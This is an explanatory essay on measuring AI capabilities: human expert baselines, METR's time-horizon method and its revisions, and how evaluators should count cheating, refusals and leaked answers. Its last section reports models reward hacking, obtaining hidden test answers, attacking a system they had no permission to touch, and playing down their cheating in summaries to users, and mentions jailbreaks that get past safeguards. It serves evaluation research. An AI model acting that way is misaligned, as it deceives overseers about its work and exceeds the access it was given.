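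How a model compares with human experts depends on which statistic is used to summarise the experts' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94% on this task, which is 94 percentage points above the median expert, 61 above the average and 6 below the best. An evaluator could truthfully report either that the model far exceeded typical experts or that it fell short of the best expert.

Comparing a model with the average or median expert suits a claim that it could replace an ordinary specialist, while comparing it with the best performer suits a claim that it can do what no available person can. The score that only one expert in ten exceeds is a reasonable test of whether a model matches leading specialists, but estimating it takes more people than most baselines have. Among 12 randomly chosen experts, there is a 28% chance that none belongs to the top tenth of the profession. An evaluator would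 need 29 experts to reduce that chance below 5%.

With a group this small, evaluators can publish every person's score without names. Readers could then work out whichever statistic they needed.

Human scores also need confidence intervals. The 12 experts averaged 33%, with a small-sample interval from about 7% to 59%. Every model's average is above that range, so it is fairly secure that these models beat the average expert of this kind on this task. Their percentile ranks are much less certain. A model that beat 11 of the 12 experts is at the "92nd percentile", but Wilson's method gives a range from 65% to 99%, so the model may be better than nearly all such experts or only about two-thirds of them.

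### Everyone together or one person at a time

When ARC Prize (2025) launched the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, its results table gave two human scores that seem to contradict each other, 100% for "Human panel (at least 2 humans)" and 60% for "Human panel (average)". Public reasoning models scored in single digits at the time, so the choice of human score hardly affected the conclusion. A model that scores 80% would beat the human average but fall short of the 100% score.

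Both figures come from the same testing programme. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe 407 people who worked on candidate puzzles in a conference room. About nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved within two attempts. The 100% therefore results from how the designers chose the puzzles, while the 60% is how often a typical participant succeeded.

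A puzzle can pass the two-person rule even if most people can't solve it. If ten randomly chosen people try it independently, the chance that at least two succeed is:

| Share of people able to solve the puzzle | Chance that at least 2 of 10 solve it |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 40% | 95% |
| 60% | 99.8% |

A test built from such puzzles could be "100% solvable by humans" even if no one person could solve close to all of them. The percentage also depends on how many people try each puzzle. *H-ARC* (2024) found that, for 98.8% of the tasks in the original ARC test, at least one person had solved the task. About ten people had tried each one, and the paper expected the share to rise with more people. If 5% of people can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one person in a group of ten solves it is 40%, but in a group of 100 it is over 99%.

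A group result like this resembles pass@k for a model, since a puzzle counts as solved if enough attempts succeed. A fair comparison for "at least two people out of ten" is the share of puzzles that a model solves in at least two of ten runs. The model's ordinary score should be compared with the average person's score.

Even the average depends on how results are counted. Chollet and colleagues report that people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, including grids from puzzles that didn't make it into the final test. They also report 66% across attempts and 75% when they aggregate the results by task.

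These averages may understate what people could do. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per correct puzzle on top of a fixed fee, so they could earn the most by abandoning hard puzzles quickly. The researchers counted any puzzle viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt, so many of those abandoned puzzles would count as failures. Participants would probably have averaged higher on a fixed set of puzzles with no time limit.

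Comparing scores across tests in the launch table is also risky. In the top row, which gives human scores, the 98% on the original ARC test seems to be the score of one of the two people who first checked its private puzzles, while the 100% on ARC-AGI-2 is the result of the two-person rule. Side by side, these scores make ARC-AGI-2 look slightly easier, although Chollet and colleagues designed its puzzles to require more thought. Epoch AI avoids some of this confusion by giving the two-person rule and the 60% average in the same sentence.

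ARC-AGI-3, the successor test, has the same gap between what a group can do and what one person can do. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, at least two people beat each game. The results for the 25 public games add up to 145 wins in 342 plays, or 42%. In one game, only two of 14 players won.

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 measure efficiency, not the share of wins. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the human standard, then switched to the median player, partly because one lucky early choice could set an unreasonable standard. A model that scores 100% is at least as efficient as the median player on every level of every game, which very few people could achieve. ARC Prize could make the scale easier to interpret by publishing the average participant's score under the same formula.

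### The number of hours

Whether people or models score higher can depend on how much time they have. RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues at METR, 2024) consists of seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering. To set a baseline, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. The researchers compared the experts with AI agents at several total time budgets. When they divided a budget into separate attempts, they counted the best result.

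With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours spread over several attempts. Depending on which time limit it reported, a company could have used this study to announce that AI had overtaken research engineers or that it was far behind them.

People probably gained more from extra time because they spent the first hours understanding the problem, while agents quickly produced something that worked and then struggled to improve it. Research projects take weeks, so the longer time limits were the better guide to whether agents could replace researchers in 2024. A report that uses only one time limit should explain why that limit matches the work readers care about, but a chart of human and agent scores against hours would be better.

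Models have improved a lot since then. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) allowed much longer attempts, with up to 40 hours of computing on one specialised chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. It tested how well people and models could design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. Both described each experiment to the same coding agent, which carried it out, so the comparison was not affected by differences in programming skill, as it had been in ABC-Bench.

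Jaffe and Sherburn's 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. To compare a model with this baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn take the lower of the two final scores and measure how much computing the higher scorer needed to reach it. If the expert finished with that score after 40 hours and the model passed it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

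Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average, so an equal dollar budget would have allowed many more attempts. TasteVal isn't a repeat of RE-Bench, and its tasks give quick feedback and are easy to check, which may favour models. But its results are strong evidence against assuming that people still outperform models whenever they have a few days.

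The human baseline in that result is less certain than the interval suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, which doesn't show how the result would change with different experts. With only a few people per task, one exceptional expert could change the baseline considerably. The best score also tends to rise with the number of experts. If experts' scores followed a bell curve, the best of three would on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12 about 1.6. Evaluators who report that a model beat their best expert should therefore also report how many experts they tested.

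### Experts who work with AI

Most baseline studies don't allow participants to use AI. Liu and colleagues enforced this rule with screenshots from the freelance platform Upwork and compared people's submissions with answers from AI models. These checks are sensible but can't catch someone who uses a phone and rewrites the answer. Such cheating can badly distort a small sample. Seven experts scored about zero on the DNA design task. If two of them had secretly submitted a model's answer that scored 94%, the experts' average would have risen from 33% to 49%, and the models' lead would have looked smaller.

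Banning AI also makes the comparison less like ordinary work. A baseline of unaided experts can show whether a model has the knowledge that used to require a specialist. It can't show what a new model adds, because many specialists, and presumably many attackers, already use older models. To measure that, evaluators could add a group who may use any model already on the market. Trials that give people access to a model are a separate kind of study, but evaluators should at least report a baseline's date and whether participants could use AI, as in "experts without AI, spring 2026", because "experts" alone may not mean much in five years.

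### The cost of a baseline

Evaluators may object that experts are scarce and slow, and that a company releasing a model every few months can't recruit virologists each time. Legal obstacles can be worse than the expense. In another of their sample write-ups, McCaslin and colleagues imagine a developer whose questions fall under US export controls. It can recruit only people of certain nationalities and needs 6 to 12 months for approvals.

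However, a human baseline often costs less than people might expect. ABC-Bench's 34 scored submissions cost $6,800, at $200 each, and the whole exercise took participants 175 hours. Recruitment and supervision add to the cost, but ARC Prize spent at least $17,000 on each of its twelve tests of GPT-6 Astra. A company can also reuse a human baseline for every later model, as long as the questions and rules stay the same. If the full test is too long for people, each person can answer a random part of it, and the evaluators can compare that person with the model on those questions alone.

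A small baseline can be enough when the gap between the model and the experts is large. Suppose ten specialists take our 50-item troubleshooting test and average 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average of such specialists on these questions runs from about 29% to 51%. A model that scores 56% is above this interval, so the developer has good reason to say it beat the average specialist of this kind. A model that scores 45% might be better or worse than that average, and the developer would need to test more people to find out. In both cases, if the developer reports the ten specialists' training, pay and time, readers learn more than they would from an unexplained claim of "expert-level performance".

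Some tests will still have no baseline, and McCaslin and colleagues accept two main reasons for this. A baseline may be infeasible, for example because the task involves making a banned substance, or it may be uninformative because earlier models have already far surpassed experts. They ask the developer to explain the reason, support it with evidence such as a cost estimate, and give readers another point of comparison.

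A developer with a weaker model can compare it with a stronger one that is already available. This takes little effort, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that each model can look acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of danger keeps rising. Alternatively, a panel of specialists can decide what scores would be worrying. In one sample write-up, eight experts agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. The developer should get these thresholds from the panel before it sees the model's score. The thresholds are still guesses about a test the panel may never have taken, so it would help to have the panel take it first.

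## Human working time as a scale

Each baseline described so far applies to one test. METR also uses human working time to build a scale that covers many tests. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. Hours of work are easier to picture than a percentage on an unfamiliar test, which helps explain why METR's chart is widely quoted and often misread.

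### From tasks to a horizon

The original suite had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

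Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance. It then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rates:

p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t. The fitting program chooses h and β for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from a large family of similar ones count for less in the fit, so that twenty variants of one puzzle can't dominate it. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

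horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two values determine its curve:

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.58

For an 8-hour task, the formula gives 1 / (1 + (480/289)^0.58), or about 43%. Other lengths work the same way:

| Time a skilled person needs | Success rate implied by the curve |
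|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours, but according to the curve, it fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes more than a quarter of day-long ones. The horizon therefore does not mean that the model can be trusted with anything shorter or will fail at anything much longer.

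METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, corrects several other misreadings. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A long list of short jobs also doesn't count as a long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks.

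A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, so an agent may solve some tasks of that length every time and others never. METR examined the results of an agent using GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

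### How METR times people

The people METR timed were contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. It paid bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it faster than others. (METR's own staff did the tasks that take seconds, in a web app that could time them precisely.)

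Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results rest on a very small and biased sample of people. The sample does affect the unit of measurement. If METR had hired people who took twice as long on every task, every horizon would have doubled without any change in the models. The growth rate would have stayed the same, because it depends on the ratios between the models' horizons. Real groups don't differ by the same factor on every task, so a different sample could also change the trend somewhat.

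Knowledge of the codebase affects working time even more than general skill does. Kwa and colleagues gave five real issues from one of METR's software projects to contractors and to the project's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. On one issue, a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore describes its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. If these ratios held across the suite, Opus 4.5's 289 minutes would correspond to between 16 and 58 minutes of a maintainer's time, though five issues are weak evidence for a general conversion.

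METR discards the attempts of people who fail a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of very slow attempts. If two of four people finish a task, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 4.5) = 3 hours. METR would label this a three-hour task, even though half of the people couldn't do it in eight hours. A model that failed it would be scored as failing a three-hour task, so its estimated time horizon would be too short.

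Such failures were common. Only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded. METR left out the rest because some people lacked the right expertise and its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to an easier task. When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models, it was only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid the contractors for up to 8 hours per task. The researchers consider that figure artificially low, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a five-hour horizon is worse than a person who has five hours.

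If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person. In the original suite, 21 tasks had estimated times. The longest tasks are the most expensive to time, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The top of the scale, where the strongest models now score, therefore depends mostly on estimates.

METR checked those estimates against measured times where it had both. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled 16 hours might well take anywhere from 4 to 64. Single timed attempts were only a little better, with 80% within a factor of three. Random errors of this size probably inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest labels are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. METR's rough correction would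 cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though the true figure is very uncertain. The discarded failures have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### What moved when the models did not

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original estimates with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, leaving 228. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to AISI's, which is called Inspect. Then it tested 14 existing models again:

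| Model | Original 50% horizon | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times GPT-4's under the original method and 59 times under the new one. Because older models' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR believes the added tasks differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

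Changing the software seems to have mattered less than changing the tasks. When METR ran the original tasks in both programs, Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect. Two of the five models tested, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts and tools suited them.

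In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in the curve-fitting. The program had penalised large values of β (a form of regularisation), which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, but raised weak models' 50% horizons and nearly all 80% horizons. The values in the table above predate this correction and shouldn't be compared with later ones.

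A flatter curve can lengthen a strong model's horizon because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where the model starts to fail. The point where the curve crosses 50% therefore depends heavily on its slope, which short tasks help to determine. METR demonstrated this with Opus 4.6, which had occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data to count every task under 15 minutes as passed, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9.

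A few tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on the RE-Bench tasks. METR found no sign that it had memorised them, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them. The model may simply be good at optimisation problems like those in RE-Bench.

By May, the suite was no longer hard enough. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so the part of the interval above that is extrapolated. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the interval for Opus 4.6 had been even wider, from 5 to 66 hours.

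On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

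The new tasks should help with the ceiling, but they will probably make the timing problem worse. Paying several experts to spend weeks on one task is expensive, so a longer scale is likely to rely even more on estimated times.

### Objections and replies

Some critics think that 50% success is too low a bar. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main weakness of these systems and that a chart of 50% success doesn't address it. METR replies that 80% horizons have grown at a similar rate, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result. Opus 4.5's curve, for example, puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

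A 50% horizon is easier to measure than an 80% horizon, and for attackers who can retry, even 50% may be too strict a threshold. But it's a poor guide to work that has to succeed the first time, so evaluators should always report the 80% horizon next to it. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is one-eleventh as long as the 50% horizon.

A second dispute concerns how well the tasks represent ordinary work. Kwa and colleagues themselves list several differences. A program can score every task, the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, a single mistake usually doesn't ruin the attempt, and no other agents compete or cooperate. Models did worse on the "messier" tasks in the suite but improved on them at a similar rate. In later work on other fields, METR again found exponential growth, but with very different time horizons. It also found that success rates dropped substantially when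 it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic score.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that companies' internal data now show how misleading the chart is. Some of the best data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

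METR's formula can turn those figures into rough horizons, if we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

These are curves through two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the data, but they support much of Naam's case. The October 50% horizon is far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for Opus 4.6, a model released in February, and the 80% horizon hardly grew. However, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is rapid growth. The gap between the October horizon and METR's estimate may also be smaller than it looks. If OpenAI's time estimates refer to researchers who know its code, they are closer to a maintainer's time than a contractor's, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long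 as maintainers.

How much the choice of tasks matters depends on the dangerous capability being assessed. METR's suite includes cybersecurity and machine-learning work, so a long horizon is relevant evidence about hacking and automated AI research, but it provides very little evidence about whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

The small number of long tasks is harder to defend. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and that the suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. A co-author of the METR paper, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.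 METR has since added tasks and keeps most of them private, but it still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

Critics also question the curve. METR tried a range of reasonable alternatives, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The results generally stayed inside the published intervals, which supports the intervals, but the point estimates are sensitive to the choice of curve. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen tasks. This suggests that METR's data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each model, which makes the 80% horizons of individual models especially doubtful.

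*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. An agent's 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, more than three times METR's estimate of 27 minutes, so either its chance of failing isn't constant or its failures on short tasks have distorted the fit.

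The most fundamental objection is to using the time people take as a measure of difficulty, which *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, calls a flawed premise. Some tasks are slow for people because they involve a lot of typing, others because they require an insight, and only the second kind may be hard for a model. METR accepts that human time is a very imperfect proxy. It does work on average, since differences in human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates in the original study.

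The difficulty of a task for models doesn't rise evenly with the time it takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A likely reason is that people spend much of a short task on overheads. When METR watched recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, it found that people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

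### Which comparisons hold up

The measure is most reliable over long periods. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, released in 2025, about 110 minutes. No choice of curve or contractors could explain an increase of more than 3,000 times. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models' horizons together. The January 2026 revision shows that even the estimated growth rate can change noticeably over a period as short as three years.

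Readers can also compare two models if METR tested both on the same version of the suite and the gap between their horizons is large. If the gap is small, a paired comparison is again better than METR's separate intervals. One way is to draw a random sample of the tasks, calculate both models' horizons from it and record their ratio, then repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the ratios would show whether one model is really ahead. METR publishes its data, so outsiders can do this too.

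A horizon from one version of the suite shouldn't be compared with a horizon from another version, or with a company's internal figures, unless someone has tested the same models both ways. METR also checks successful runs for cheating, which can change a horizon considerably, so cheating needs to be handled the same way in both figures.

Two sentences are enough to report a horizon carefully. For Opus 4.5, they could read: "On the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1, before the correction of March 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, five had measured human times."

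## Cheating, refusals, leaked answers and deliberate underperformance

Most scores, including METR's time horizons, rest on the assumption that a model did the work if it passed a task and couldn't do it if it failed. But a model can pass by exploiting a flaw in the test (reward hacking) or because it already had the answer (contamination), and it can fail because it refused or deliberately held back (sandbagging). Adding more runs doesn't correct these errors, and confidence intervals don't account for them. Evaluators have to examine what the model did to find the affected runs, then decide how to count them.

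### Finding the runs that cheated

METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. Which strategies are forbidden depends on the instructions, and METR believes their exact wording also affects how often a model cheats. Evaluators who report a cheating rate should therefore publish what they told the model about shortcuts.

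A full set of METR's tests has about 1,000 runs, too many for people to read closely. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs, and METR rescores them where necessary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that people check automated scanners like these in the same way as autograders. The sample they check needs to include successes that the scanner didn't flag, since any undetected cheating would be among them. If reviewers read 30 of these, chosen at random, and find no cheating, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of cheating among unflagged successes still extends to 11%.

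Reviewers also need to see the model's reasoning, because its account of its own work can be misleading. AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's report on the model, it often played down or left out its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, even though it called the same strategies cheating in its reasoning.

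Another method is to plant a shortcut and see whether the model takes it. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and placed a second secret string in a system that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the test used only two planted systems and provides limited evidence about other tasks. The 55.4% also doesn't measure how often Sol cheats in general, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that were nearly or completely impossible.

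### Three ways to count them

Suppose a model makes 100 runs. It succeeds honestly in 50, fails honestly in 30 and gets credit by cheating in 20. The score depends on how the evaluators treat those 20 runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Calculation | Score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 50/100 | 50% |
| Drop | 50/80 | 62.5% |
| Count as successes | 70/100 | 70% |

Evaluators usually want to know how often the model would have succeeded if no shortcut had been available. That rate is 50% if the model would have failed all 20 runs in which it cheated, and 70% if it would have solved them all. If the reviewers caught every cheating run, the true rate for this set of runs lies between those two figures.

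Dropping the runs looks like a neutral compromise, but it assumes that the model would have solved the same share of them as of the others. That is unlikely if it cheats more on hard tasks, where it has more reason to look for a shortcut. Suppose half of the 100 runs were on easy tasks and half on hard ones:

| | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate without cheating runs |
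|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 runs on easy tasks | 40 | 8 | 2 | 83% |
| 50 runs on hard tasks | 10 | 22 | 18 | 31% |

Dropping the cheating runs leaves 48 easy runs and 32 hard ones, which makes the test easier. Giving the two groups equal weight again would lower the score from 62.5% to 57%. Even that is probably too high, because the model may have cheated on the hardest of the hard tasks. If it cheated in every run of a task, dropping those runs leaves no evidence about that task, and reweighting can't fix that.

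METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which is a sensible rule for the headline score. But this can make a model look safer than it is, because the model gets no credit when it cheats on a task it could have solved honestly. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of honest successes, honest failures and cheating runs, so that readers can apply their own rule. If time allows, evaluators should also fix the task or clarify its instructions and run it again.

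Evaluators also need a rule for failed attempts to cheat, because a model might try a shortcut, fail, and then solve the task properly. OpenAI reports that AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples on cyber tasks and 15% of GPT-5.5's. Those percentages don't show how many points the models gained by cheating, so they can't be used to correct a score.

In a hacking test, cheating can itself be evidence of a dangerous skill. During one impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol's actions on an outside service triggered a security alert at AISI. A model that breaks into the grading system has shown hacking ability, even though it hasn't completed its assigned attack. Evaluators should describe such cases separately instead of just counting them as failures.

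### METR's two cases

In the GPT-5.4 case OpenAI describes, disqualifying the successes that came from reward hacking cut the horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. Disqualifying a fairly small number of runs can have that effect because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. If GPT-5.4's curve were as steep as the one calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.5, a 13-hour horizon would imply 57% success on eight-hour tasks, and a 6-hour horizon would imply 46%. The reviewers would have had to disqualify only about one in nine runs on those tasks. OpenAI recommends reporting which successes the evaluators disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

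GPT-5.6 Sol was a much harder case. In June 2026, METR reported that it had detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model tested in the same basic agent harness. In some runs, the model had obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. The three counting rules gave very different horizons:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
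| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, so the result depends far more on how METR detects and treats cheating than on the honest runs. The 11.3 hours would be too low if the model could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, so the upper end of that estimate's interval is more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours credits the model with work it didn't do, and it is far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts its suite.

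AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat slightly less often than GPT-5.5. This is compatible with METR's finding, because the two organisations used different tasks and harnesses, and METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5 by May. A cheating rate describes a model on a particular test, so evaluators shouldn't use a rate from a different test to adjust their own results.

METR still didn't believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, because scores on other benchmarks, shared by OpenAI, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on evidence from outside METR's test, some of it supplied by the model's developer. METR was right to publish all three horizons, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would have thought that METR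 had measured Sol about as well as earlier models.

### Refusals

Refusals create a similar counting problem. In the earlier 50-question laboratory test, the model answered 28 questions correctly and refused ten, so it scored 56% with refusals counted as failures and 70% with the refused questions excluded. It would have scored 76% if it had answered all ten refused questions correctly. Readers need the number of refusals to work out this range, and they may take the 56% for the model's ability if they see only that score.

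Leaving out the refused questions can also change what the test measures. Models are most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, so the 70% may be the model's score on the 40 least dangerous ones. A developer should say which topics the model refused to discuss, at least in general terms.

Evaluators can find plain refusals by searching for standard phrases such as "I can't help with that", but they need people or a validated scanner to catch answers that are deliberately vague or leave out the important step. In agentic tasks, a model may work for hours and refuse near the end, so evaluators should count every run that includes a refusal at any stage. They should count blocks by an outside filter separately, because they can switch the filter off.

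OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, show how much safeguards can affect a score. The model scored 83.6% without a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). With blocking switched off and the best jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search, it scored 83.0%, so the jailbreak had hardly damaged its skills. When the safeguards could block it, the same attack succeeded on 10% of tasks, and it succeeded on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

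The 0% result is good evidence that the safeguards stop that attack, but it is no evidence about the model's underlying knowledge. AISI found other jailbreaks in every round of its own tests, often within hours, and these also seemed to preserve the model's hacking abilities.

Evaluators can measure ability directly with a helpful-only version of the model. If that version answers the ten refused questions and gets four right, adding the original 28 gives 32 out of 50, or 64%. Evaluators can check this result by giving the helpful-only version the other 40 questions too. If it gets about 28 right, its different training probably hasn't changed its knowledge much. If it gets only 20, its score of four out of ten probably underestimates the original model's ability as well.

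METR had access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol and to a "railfree" version, a term it doesn't define. Readers might guess that this version lacks some safeguards, but they can't interpret its results without knowing which ones.

### Leaked answers

A model may have seen test questions or answers during training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. The simplest protection is to keep both private. But a question is no longer fully private once an evaluator sends it to a developer's servers, so evaluators should say whether the developer could store it or use it in training.

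If a test has both public and private questions, evaluators can check directly for leaked answers by comparing the scores on each. Suppose our model got 16 of 20 public questions right (80%) and 12 of 30 private ones (40%). Its overall score would be 56%, but the 40% would better indicate how it handles unfamiliar problems. The public questions might just be easier, though. The evaluators could test that by running an older model that finished training before the public questions came out. If it shows the same 40-point gap, the questions probably differ in difficulty, whereas a much smaller gap would suggest that the new model has seen the public ones.

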